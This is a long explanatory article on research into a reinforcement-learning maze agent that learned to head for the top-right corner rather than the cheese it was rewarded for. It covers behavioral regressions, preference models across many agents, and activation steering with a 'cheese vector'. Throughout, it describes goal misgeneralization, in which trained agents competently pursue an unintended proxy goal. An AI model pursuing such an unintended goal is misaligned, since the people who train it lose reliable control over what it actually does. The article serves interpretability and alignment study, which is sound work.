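# Combining Activation Interventions with Behavioral Tests to Tell a Network's Goals from Its Skills

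## The maze agent and two readings of what it learned

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward when it does what its designers want. The agent is usually a neural network. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it has learned. They can put it in new situations and record its choices (a behavioral test). They can also change some of the numbers inside the network while it runs and see how its choices change (an activation intervention).

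Researchers have used both activation interventions and behavioral tests to study a network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it on the way to the corner. Editing the network's activations can make the agent ignore the cheese or go to a spot the experimenter chose. One could say that the agent wants the cheese, or that it has merely learned to move toward a corner. Finding a steerable state inside the network may not help us decide between these descriptions any better than observing the mouse's choices does.

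### The training setup

Langosco and colleagues adapted the maze from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. In the original game, the cheese is at a random spot. They first trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they tested it with cheese at random spots, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They then trained agents on mazes where the cheese was within a square region at that corner, using a different region size for each agent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the internals of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They count 15 networks, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares.

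Mini and colleagues focused on the agent trained with the 5 by 5 region. The agents with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The 5 by 5 agent falls between these extremes, and its mixed behavior is puzzling.

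The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. They can be as large as 25 by 25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the grid around smaller ones. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated mazes.

At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 color image of the whole maze and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. It has no memory of earlier steps, so if it has anything like a goal, the network has to compute that goal again from each image.

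### Inside the network

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors across its whole input, so its output keeps the layout of the maze. For example, a number at the upper left of the output mostly reflects what is at the upper left of the image.

A forward pass is one run of the computation, from image to action. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and unlike the parameters, they differ from image to image. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a stack of grids called channels. Mini and colleagues worked mainly at a layer about halfway through the network. That layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in all. Each activation there corresponds to a patch of maze roughly one and a half squares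 wide.

The forward pass outputs a probability for each of the five actions. The trained network's policy is its rule for turning its observations into these probabilities. The agent samples the mouse's next move from them, so it can take different routes through the same maze on different runs. The network's second output, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses that estimate to adjust the policy.

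In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which one it prefers. The informative mazes contain a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Most tests on this agent are based on what it does there.

### Three readings

Langosco and colleagues treat the corner-seeking as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting gets stuck or acts at random. A mouse that finds its way through a large maze to an empty corner is plainly competent at something, and there are at least three accounts of what that is.

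On the goal reading, the agent's behavior is directed at reaching the cheese, though "cheese" may not describe the goal precisely. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. If this agent had a goal, it was closer to reaching "the yellow thing" than to reaching the diagonal line its designers intended.

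On the skill reading, the agent learned a way of moving toward the top-right corner in which the cheese plays little or no part. Mini and colleagues favor the mixed reading, in which the agent has "multiple context-dependent goals", including the cheese and the corner, whose strength depends on the maze. They base this partly on being able to predict the agent's choices from the maze's layout.

Training cannot distinguish between the goal and skill readings where both kinds of agent would earn the same reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define this precisely for a rebuilt version of the task with the corner at the top left. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese, and distinguishing if some policy that is best at reaching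 the corner does markedly worse at reaching the cheese.

Suppose that a share α of the training mazes is distinguishing and that the total reward in a maze runs from 0 to 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score by a small margin ε. If α ≤ ε, the corner policy scores well enough that training could produce it. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which policy emerges depends on what the network and the training method make easy to learn.

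With a 1 by 1 region, α is zero. With a 5 by 5 region, the cheese often lies a few squares from the corner, and in the smallest mazes the region covers the whole maze. A memoryless agent that ignored the cheese would find it in such places only by luck, since its action probabilities at a given square would be the same wherever the cheese lay. So the strictest version of the skill reading, in which the cheese plays no role, is hard to reconcile with an agent that learned to collect its reward reliably.

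Training did not settle whether distant cheese affects where the agent goes. In a large training maze, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same until the last stretch, so "go to the top right, then take any cheese close by" earns almost the same reward as "go to the cheese". The dispute is over whether the agent learned the first policy, the second, or a blend in which distant cheese has a weaker pull.

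### Two ambiguities

An agent that heads for the corner might have the corner as its goal and find its way there around any walls. It might instead follow a routine, such as preferring openings that lead up and to the right, without aiming for any destination. Langosco and colleagues met the same problem in CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent had learned either to move right or to go to the wall. To find out which, they made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic, however, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

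Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a goal from a routine. They compare how probable an observed path is under two hypotheses. One is a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function:

p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) · prior(R)

The method compares how probable a path is under a mixture of agents and under a mixture of "devices", fixed rules that turn an observation into an action without pursuing anything. If the agent mixture makes the path more probable, the behavior counts as goal-directed. The researchers tried this on a simple 20 by 20 grid, with paths they generated by hand to imitate their trained agents. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directedness for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route.

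By that standard, the maze agent's trips to the corner would probably count as pursuit of a goal. But the devices in the comparison received only the type of cell directly ahead as input. A rule that used the whole maze as input, as the network does, could imitate a corner-seeker far better, and the result would then depend much more on the priors. Langosco and colleagues say that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

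The other ambiguity is why the agent sometimes misses the cheese. It may not want the cheese, or it may be unable to see it in that position or get to it. Langosco and colleagues raise the second possibility in passing, writing that a coin-trained agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. Outright blindness is less likely because the convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere. But the network's final layers weigh each position separately, and they were never trained on cheese in, say, the lower left of a large maze. The agent does reach distant cheese in some mazes, but this shows only that it has the ability in those mazes.

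*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into its definition. An agent misgeneralizes its goal only if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behavior fits some other goal. Otherwise, the failure is a capability failure. The paper provisionally defines an agent as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning from scratch.

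Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a 3D world that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward. Their definition of this second kind of failure doesn't require the agent to have a "desire" or an internal representation of a goal. It can therefore establish that an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal, but it leaves open what inside the network produces the behavior.

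### What depends on the answer

The readings make different predictions when the cheese is down a side branch far from the corner. An agent that fits the goal reading turns off toward the cheese, provided it can see it and find the way, while one that fits the skill reading walks past. Under the mixed reading, the odds of turning off depend on the layout, for instance on how far away the cheese is. If the cheese is removed, the skill reading predicts the usual trip to the corner, while the goal reading by itself predicts no particular destination. In some mazes the real agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, which suggests that all three readings are incomplete.

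The two readings also require different fixes. If the agent is pursuing the cheese but handles unfamiliar positions badly, it needs practice at seeing and reaching cheese in those positions. If it is pursuing the corner, it needs training on mazes where going to the corner reduces its reward, because better maze-solving would only get it to the wrong place more efficiently. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

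In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Maze tasks seem to require a larger share. In the rebuilt cheese task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training kept producing corner-seekers until about 10% of the mazes distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Methods that select mazes with high regret (a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one) worked with 1%, and some with less.

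On the mixed reading, the pull toward cheese already exists, so a smaller repair might be enough, perhaps rebalancing the pulls inside the network without retraining it. Retraining may also leave more of the old preferences in place than it appears to. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, most of them with a second stage of training on another object. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often, so the preferences were fairly coherent. Agents still put some value on features of the first object after the second stage, even when those features had no part in the new task. Brown and Young are concerned with frontier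 AI systems, which developers also train in several stages. If the same holds for places, a maze agent retrained on scattered cheese could learn to seek the cheese and still keep some of its old pull toward the corner.

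## Behavioral tests: when the agent goes to the cheese and when it does not

The three readings predict different choices at a decision square, so the most direct test is to run the agent through many mazes and count how often it reaches the cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They excluded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

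Each of those successes took the agent off the path to the corner. The agents with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese this far out, which is how a corner-seeker would behave on this test. The 5 by 5 agent clearly behaves differently, so it is not just following a routine for reaching the corner.

The results also rule out an agent that pursues only the cheese and is fully competent at reaching it. Every maze was solvable, and by the end of training the agent was reaching the cheese in nearly every episode, but in these tests it missed more than a quarter of the time. The 71.4% success rate is not a general measure of how much the agent prefers cheese, because some of the misses were not trips to the corner and the rate depends on the mix of maze sizes.

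### Three distances

If the agent simply went for the cheese at random 71% of the time, nothing about a maze would help to predict its choice. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for features of the maze that did. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. With p as the probability that the agent reaches the cheese and d₁, d₂ and d₃ as three distances, the model is

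log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

They fitted the coefficients b on 80% of the mazes, tested the predictions on the remaining 20%, and averaged the accuracy over ten random splits. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is a little over a third fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its moves.

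| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps along the path | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

All the coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grows. This is expected for the distance the agent must walk. It is more surprising for the distance from the cheese to the corner, which has nothing to do with the length of the walk. Yet removing that distance lowers the model's accuracy the most.

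Two mazes illustrate the effect. In the first, Mini and colleagues found that the agent makes a detour of four squares for cheese fairly near the corner. In the second, the agent walks past cheese that is near the start and only two squares off its route. This cheese is closer to the agent than the cheese in the first maze, both in steps and in a straight line. Two hand-picked mazes can't establish a trend, but they rule out the idea that only the distance between agent and cheese matters.

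The researchers also plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the corner. The agent always found the cheese within the top-right 5 by 5 squares, and its success rate declined nonlinearly outside them. Some parts of the plot are based on small samples, with as few as 35 mazes in one 5 by 5 block.

### How far to trust the regression

Two of the candidate distances, the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it, have a correlation of 0.886 in mazes with a decision square. Many combinations of coefficients can therefore fit the data about equally well in a regression, and one coefficient may even have the wrong sign.

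An early version of the analysis had this problem. It included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right region, and gave it a positive coefficient, which suggested that the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was farther away. After a reader warned about correlated features, two members of the team, Grietzer and Turner, reworked the statistics in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (2023). They started with eleven measurements and kept the six that beat the 71.4% baseline on their own. They then fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three distances in the table kept the same sign throughout.

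They concluded, perhaps too quickly, that the fourth distance was a statistical artifact. Another reader pointed out that if a long walk to the cheese discourages the agent from going there, a long walk to the corner should discourage it from going to the corner, making it more likely to go to the cheese. Such an effect could well be real and show up only after the regression has accounted for the other distances.

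Grietzer and Turner say they are confident about two of the three remaining distances, the walking distance and the cheese-to-corner distance, but have only weak evidence for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, they could drop the straight-line distance without losing any accuracy. The coefficient for the cheese-to-corner distance changed sign a few times when they fitted random subsets of the measurements, although the later paper reports no such changes. They describe their procedure as non-rigorous.

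They got better evidence of cause and effect by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances fixed, the agent became less likely to take the first step toward it. The first step matters because the agent moves partly at random, so it would fail more often on a longer path even if it were equally drawn to the cheese. If it had a 2% chance of wandering off for good at each step, for example, it would complete a 5-step branch about 90% of the time and a 30-step branch only 55% of the time. Such accumulated errors can't explain the fall in the first-step probability.

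Of the 15 networks, 13 were trained with a region of 3 by 3 or larger, counting the 5 by 5 agent. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three distances to each of these, using about 550 mazes per agent. The walking distance and the cheese-to-corner distance had negative coefficients in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, so its effect is again less certain than the other two. Even the agent trained with a 15 by 15 region sometimes goes to the corner, although in many mazes a region of that size covers every square.

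### Weaker desire or poorer detection

These results fit the mixed reading well. But an agent that wanted only cheese and often failed to detect it would also be predictable from the layout, because it would miss distant cheese more often than nearby cheese and take some default route when it did.

The training history doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Grietzer and Turner note that in almost every training maze with a decision square, that square lay inside the 5 by 5 region, so the agent earned its reward for turning off toward cheese when the mouse, the cheese and the corner were all close together. They suspect this produced a drive toward cheese that grows stronger the more a maze resembles those conditions. The idea comes from shard theory, which holds that training builds many drives, or "shards", each triggered by particular circumstances. But the same history would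 also have given the network the most practice at detecting cheese in that corner and reaching it from nearby.

The network's structure makes a detection problem plausible. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short way across the image. At the layer halfway through the network, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can influence only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle can influence 100. Later layers must combine this information with the mouse's position, and they may do so less well over long distances. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes channels near the end of the network that indicate the way to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but often indicate the way to the corner when it is elsewhere.

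Distance alone doesn't explain why the agent sometimes fails to go to the cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the network with the mouse on every open square of a maze and drew its action probabilities as arrows. In one maze, the arrows lead a mouse just three squares from the cheese away to the top-right corner. If the agent can make a four-square detour elsewhere, three squares is not too far for it to see. To explain this case as a failure of detection, we would have to assume that the network registers cheese poorly in certain parts of the image, or fails to use what it registers there. The agent's choices alone don't show whether that assumption is true.

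The pull toward the corner is also poorly defined. In several mazes, the agent stops well short of the top-right 5 by 5 squares, and in one it settles toward the bottom right. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed these cases as exceptions but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". An agent that had the corner as its goal and could find the way would have no reason to stop early. Perhaps this agent has a looser tendency to move up or right, which usually leads to the corner but can leave it stuck elsewhere. The regressions can't test this, because they predict only whether the agent reaches the cheese.

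### Whether going to the corner paid

One argument for the mixed reading is that, during training, the 1 by 1 agent earned the same reward for going to the corner as for going to the cheese.

In the online discussion of the work by Mini and colleagues, one participant argued that "go to the corner" was not a goal that maximized training reward for the 5 by 5 agent. The cheese could be on any open square of the region, so a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often have earned nothing. Yet at test the agent often behaves as if it had that goal. The participant concluded that the network had learned several goals, which need not maximize reward individually, and that this refutes very confident claims that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximizing goals.

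Another participant replied that hardly anyone makes such claims. If reward always took priority and the network's inductive biases only broke ties, training would nearly always produce a network that had memorized its training mazes, which few people expect.

A more serious difficulty is that the nearly optimal policy of going to the top right and then taking any nearby cheese could count as pursuing a single goal. The simplest version, in which the agent switches to seeking cheese at the region's border, does not fit the test mazes, because the agent reached the cheese in most of them even though the cheese was always outside the region. A version in which the search for cheese strengthens gradually on the way to the corner would fit better, but it is hard to say how that differs from the mixed reading.

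Grietzer and Turner consider what a single goal would have to look like. The obvious candidate assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, each discounted by the length of the walk. Such an agent's choice would depend on the number of steps to each place, but not on the straight-line distance between them. In a cleverer candidate, the agent gains value on every turn according to how close it is to the top right, gains a constant amount for standing on the cheese, discounts later value, and does not account for the episode ending when it reaches the cheese. A detour near the corner would lose this agent little value, because it would still collect most of the corner's value along the way, while a detour near the start would delay its arrival at the valuable squares. That would explain why the agent makes the longer detour and skips the shorter one.

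They doubt that a formula like this would match the data in detail, but they don't rule it out. They also point out that one choice per maze isn't enough to distinguish an agent whose priorities change as it moves from one that has a single, complicated set of priorities throughout. Almost any behavior maximizes some reward function that one could write down afterward, so a description is better supported if it predicts choices in new mazes without much adjustment. The two accounts have not yet been compared in this way.

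People also disagreed about how typical this agent is. One reader of Grietzer and Turner's analysis offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in over 90% of the test mazes. Another predicted that a slight change in training, such as spreading the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze, would produce a pure cheese-finder. One of the researchers answered that the network did not lack capacity, since a version with a quarter as many channels had also learned to get the cheese every time in training, but agreed that scattering the cheese might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. If so, the mixed pulls come largely from where the cheese was in training, and are weaker evidence about how such networks form goals in general.

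### Predicting preferences across many agents

The cheese study tested one agent on one pair of options, while Brown and Young gave each of their 108 agents 276 different choices. Each of their 8-by-8 mazes contained a goal object in one of three colors and one of four shapes, for 12 possible goals. Twelve agents learned to pursue a single goal. The other 96 began as copies of these and then trained on a second goal, which was always red or black.

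For the tests, Brown and Young added a color and two shapes that none of the agents had trained on, which brought the number of objects to 24 and the number of possible pairs to 276. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then asked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object. In their model, the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B depends only on the difference between the scores:

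P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

This requires the agent's choices to be consistent. An agent that usually picks a cross over a ring, and a ring over a diamond, must pick the cross over the diamond even more often. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. Training did not require this consistency, because it never put two objects in a maze at the same time.

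The scores also reflect how the agents were trained. Agents generalized more by shape than by color. Features of the first goal kept some of their value through the second stage of training. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature in the second goal gained much less than it otherwise would have. As a result, training on the same two goals in the opposite order could produce an agent with quite different preferences.

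Brown and Young then predicted preferences from the training history alone. Their method gives each agent ten numbers, one for each color and shape, and simulates how training would adjust them to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. Another 57 constants, shared by all the agents, describe, for example, how quickly the agents learn to value each feature. They enlarged the set to 298 agents for this part, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. With the constants fitted only on agents with one stage of training, the method predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than a model that considered only the last goal. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation.

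None of these results required looking at activations. A table of an agent's past choices or a record of its training may be enough to predict which object it will choose. But the scores average over 100 episodes per pair, so they would hide an effect like the cheese agent's, where the same object attracts the mouse in one part of the maze and not in another. The scores also don't show why an agent prefers an object. Crosses were the most influential shape, and Brown and Young link the general preference for shape over color to the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks. An agent might head for a cross because training gave crosses a high value, or because its network detects crosses more easily than rings.

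## Adding and subtracting the cheese direction

The agent's choices alone don't show whether it walks past some cheese because it is only weakly drawn to it or because it detects it poorly. To try to change the agent's response to cheese from inside the network, Mini and colleagues measured what the sight of the cheese added to the activations, then subtracted that amount as the agent moved. In most of the mazes they tried, the agent then ignored the cheese and headed toward the top right.

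In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's activations while it runs, without retraining it. The pattern here is the cheese direction, which Mini and colleagues call the "cheese vector".

### How the edit works

The researchers compute the cheese direction from two forward passes. In the first, the network receives an image of a maze with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in place. In the second, it receives the same image without the cheese. In each pass, they record the 32,768 activations at the layer halfway through the network, then subtract the second set from the first. The result is how much the cheese changes each activation at that layer when the mouse is at the start.

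Then they let the agent move. At every step, they interrupt the forward pass at the same layer, add a multiple of the direction, and let the remaining layers compute the action probabilities from the altered numbers. If A(cheese, x) stands for the activations with the cheese in the maze and the mouse on square x, then

D = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

A′(x) = A(cheese, x) + α · D

Setting α to −1 subtracts the direction, and +1 adds it. D stays the same wherever the mouse goes, so within one maze the edit acts like an extra set of fixed parameters.

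Turner, who supervised the project, illustrates this in a follow-up post with an imaginary network with only two activations at the layer. With the mouse at the start, the activations are (1, 3) when the cheese is present and (0, 2) when it is absent, so the direction is the difference, (1, 1). If the mouse later reaches a square where the activations are (0, 0) with the cheese visible, subtracting the direction gives (−1, −1), and the rest of the network runs on those values.

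On the starting square, subtracting (1, 1) from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), which is exactly what the network computes when there is no cheese, so the agent must behave there as it would in a cheese-free maze. On the second square, the edit may not reproduce the cheese-free activations. It would if those activations were (−1, −1), but not if they were (−1, 0). Turner argues that the experiment is not trivial for this reason, since the researchers compute the direction on one square and apply it on all the others.

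### The effect of subtraction

Procgen builds each maze from a number called a seed, and Mini and colleagues tested the mazes with seeds 0 to 99. They computed a new direction for each maze and looked at the action probabilities on the decision square. Subtracting the direction cut the median probability of the step toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 and made the step toward the corner much more likely. The probability of doing anything else, such as turning back or staying put, hardly changed, so the edit did not simply make the agent worse at moving through mazes. The step toward the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, where its probability rose by 0.005.

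The researchers tried the subtraction at every available layer and chose the one where the results looked interesting. This kind of search can produce a lucky result in a few mazes, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large drop across a hundred.

Any large disturbance halfway through a network might stop the agent from reaching the cheese, so as a control the researchers added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese direction. The arrows showing the agent's preferred moves became short and scattered, and the policy lost much of its coherence. Subtracting the cheese direction had left the agent moving purposefully, so the effect depends on the particular pattern of numbers.

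The random numbers also cover the whole layer and disturb far more of it than the cheese direction does. The cheese can affect at most about 100 of the 256 positions in each channel, so the direction is zero everywhere else. A closer control would restrict the random numbers to the positions that the cheese can affect.

Another of the team's experiments works as a better control, although they ran it for a different purpose. They took the direction from seed 0 and subtracted it in the small maze of seed 3, where the cheese is somewhere else. The direction was the right size and came from the network's own activations, but subtracting it had no effect. It neither turned the agent away from the cheese nor disrupted its behavior.

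Turner also repeated the subtraction on the other 14 maze agents. Before looking at most of them, he estimated an 80% chance that the technique would visibly work in at least 7 of the 14. It worked to some degree in every agent that ever goes out of its way for cheese. The 1 by 1 agent never does, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2 by 2 agent rarely does, and in the maze Turner shows, the edit changed its behavior on only one square, next to the cheese.

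The result for the 14 by 14 agent was less clean. This agent normally headed for the cheese from all the way across the maze, but the edit made it weakly avoid the cheese. Turner suggests that a smaller multiple of the direction might have worked better. He judged all these cases by eye from maps of the agents' preferred moves. The maps show that the effect isn't limited to one network, but they don't measure how strong it is in each.

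### Why adding does so little

Subtracting the direction stopped the agent from seeking cheese, but adding it in the same 100 mazes had almost no effect on the action probabilities. Trying other multiples made no appreciable difference. These results contradicted the team's first hypothesis, that the direction represented how much the agent wants cheese, because adding it should then have made the agent seek cheese more often.

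Many mazes had little room for improvement, because the median probability of the step toward the cheese was already 0.81. But half of the mazes were below that, including some in which the agent would normally have gone to the corner. A stronger desire for cheese should have raised the probability in those mazes.

A reader of Turner's post suggested that the rectifiers between the network's layers might cause such asymmetries. A rectifier leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once a number is below zero, lowering it further has no effect, so an edit can have a steady effect over some range and none beyond it. On its own, this would make subtraction level off, but subtraction is the edit that works. Addition would level off only if a rise in the cheese signal made some number in a later layer fall.

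A second reader suggested looking for where this happens by adding many different multiples of the direction, some of them very small, and recording how the output of the next few layers changed. This reader found it odd that the response should change right at zero, where the network is unedited, because a rectifier would not be expected to level off exactly there.

If the direction carries the information that there is cheese at a certain place, adding it may change nothing when the cheese is in plain view, because the network already has that information.

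Adding the direction did, however, increase cheese-seeking in the 6 by 6 agent, though Turner reports this for only one maze, seed 0. Subtracting it affected both agents in much the same way. The reason addition doesn't work in the 5 by 5 agent may depend on details that vary from one trained network to the next.

### Hiding the cheese or removing the desire

One of the researchers, Peli Grietzer, proposed that subtraction makes the network unable to see cheese at one particular place. Any desire the agent has for cheese would be unchanged, but the agent would see no cheese there to pursue. This account and the original idea of a general desire for cheese make different predictions in some tests but not in others.

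| Test | If the edit removes a general desire | If the edit hides cheese at one place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract in another maze, cheese in the same place | Agent ignores cheese | Agent ignores cheese | Agent ignores cheese |
| Subtract in another maze, cheese far from that place | Agent ignores cheese | No effect | Usually no effect |
| Add the direction | Agent seeks cheese more | Little effect if it already sees the cheese | Almost no effect |
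| Compare subtraction with deleting the cheese | Same behavior | Same behavior | Same in two of the three mazes shown |

The second test is the most informative. The mazes for seeds 0 and 795 have the cheese in the same position in the image, but their walls differ in layout and color. The direction from seed 0 still made the agent ignore the cheese in seed 795. Mini and colleagues estimate that a direction carries over to another maze only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A general desire for cheese would not depend on the cheese's position in this way.

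The limit of two squares makes sense because moving the cheese by two squares shifts its pattern in the layer by little more than one position. The old pattern still overlaps with most of the new one, so subtracting it can cancel much of the new one. If the cheese is much farther away, the subtraction acts on positions that don't contain the cheese signal.

Comparing subtraction with removing the cheese separates the two accounts less well, though it seems more direct. In the mazes for seeds 0 and 12, the agent behaved the same whether the researchers subtracted the cheese direction or removed the cheese from the maze. We would expect this if the agent could no longer see the cheese, but also if it saw the cheese and had no interest in it.

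In seed 7, the action probabilities under the two conditions were similar but not identical. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of the edit's effect, but "not the whole story". They made these comparisons by looking at maps of individual mazes. It would help to know the probability of stepping toward the cheese's original location on the same 100 decision squares when the cheese is deleted, because that is the natural comparison for 0.03.

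The transfer results rule out a general desire, but not a desire attached to a place. Halfway through the network, the activations might represent "there is cheese here" or "this is a good place to go". In an agent rewarded in training only for reaching cheese, the same activations could represent both. Subtracting them would have the same effect on the agent's route under either description.

The critic shares these layers with the policy, so its estimate of future reward might help show whether subtraction hides the cheese or removes only the attraction to it. If subtraction hides the cheese, the estimate should fall to about its value in a maze with no cheese. If the network still detects the cheese, the estimate might stay higher.

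Some of the disagreement is about what it means to want something. Turner takes "an agent wants X" to mean that X "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". By this definition, the edit removes a want, since the cheese no longer influences where the agent goes. But so does taking the cheese out of the maze or covering it with a wall. We usually think that a person who can't see the cake on the table still likes cake. To say the same of the mouse, we have to distinguish its lasting tendency to approach cheese from the information that triggers this tendency in a given maze, and the evidence suggests that subtraction acts on the information.

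### When subtraction equals deletion

Mini and colleagues don't explain why the match with deletion is exact in some mazes and approximate in others, but a reason can be inferred from the network's architecture. The error on square x is the difference between the edited activations and those the network would compute if the cheese were gone:

error(x) = [A(cheese, x) − D] − A(no cheese, x)

Writing out D and rearranging gives

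error(x) = [A(cheese, x) − A(no cheese, x)] − [A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)]

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese on the layer when the mouse is on square x, and the second is its effect when the mouse is at the start. The edit is therefore equivalent to deleting the cheese if the two effects are the same.

Each activation at this layer depends on only one patch of the image. If the cheese is outside the patch, both brackets are zero for that activation, and so is the error. If the cheese is inside the patch and the mouse is outside it, both at the start and on square x, the patch is identical for both mouse positions, so the brackets are equal and the error is again zero.

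The error can be nonzero only where the patch contains the cheese and, in at least one of the two cases, the mouse. Rectifiers and max pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighboring numbers) can make the effect of the cheese depend on whether the mouse is nearby. So the match is guaranteed to be exact when the part of the layer that the cheese affects doesn't overlap with the part that the mouse affects, either from its starting square or from its current one. Where they do overlap, the match is generally only approximate, unless the mouse is on its starting square, in which case the two brackets are identical by definition and the match is exact.

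Suppose one activation is 1 when the mouse and the cheese are both in its patch, and 0 otherwise. If the mouse starts far from the cheese, the cheese direction contains a 0 for this activation. When the mouse later comes close to the cheese, the activation rises to 1 and subtracting the direction doesn't change it, so the network still has information that the mouse is near cheese. If the mouse starts close to the cheese, the direction contains a 1. Once the mouse has moved away, the activation is 0 and subtracting the direction makes it −1, a value the network would never produce in a maze without cheese. Subtracting too much in this way might explain why the 14 by 14 agent seemed to avoid the cheese, when an agent that couldn't see it should have been indifferent.

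The condition for an exact match is quite strict. In the middle of the image, an object affects a block of about 10 by 10 positions in each channel. Two blocks are separate only if the objects are at least 10 positions apart horizontally or vertically, which is about 16 maze squares. Many pairs of squares are that far apart in a full-sized maze of 25 by 25 squares, but none are in a small maze.

This fits two of the three mazes. Seed 7, where the match was imperfect, is only 5 by 5 squares. Even in opposite corners, the mouse and the cheese would share more than half of the positions they affect. Seed 12, where the edit matched deletion, is 23 by 23.

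Seed 0 fits less well. Its maze is 13 by 13, too small for the two blocks ever to be separate, but the agent behaved the same in both conditions, so the overlap must have done little harm. One likely reason is that an object's influence is weaker toward the edge of its block, because fewer connections lead there from the object. The network may also roughly add the effects of the mouse and the cheese, in which case the brackets would be nearly equal even where the blocks overlap. Finally, small errors in the activations may leave the agent's moves unchanged.

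If this explanation is right, the mismatches should be largest when the mouse is close to the cheese, and in mazes where the cheese is close to the start. Three mazes are too few to check this, but one could measure the gap between subtraction and deletion on every open square of the 100 mazes and plot it against these two distances.

### Repeating the subtraction layer by layer

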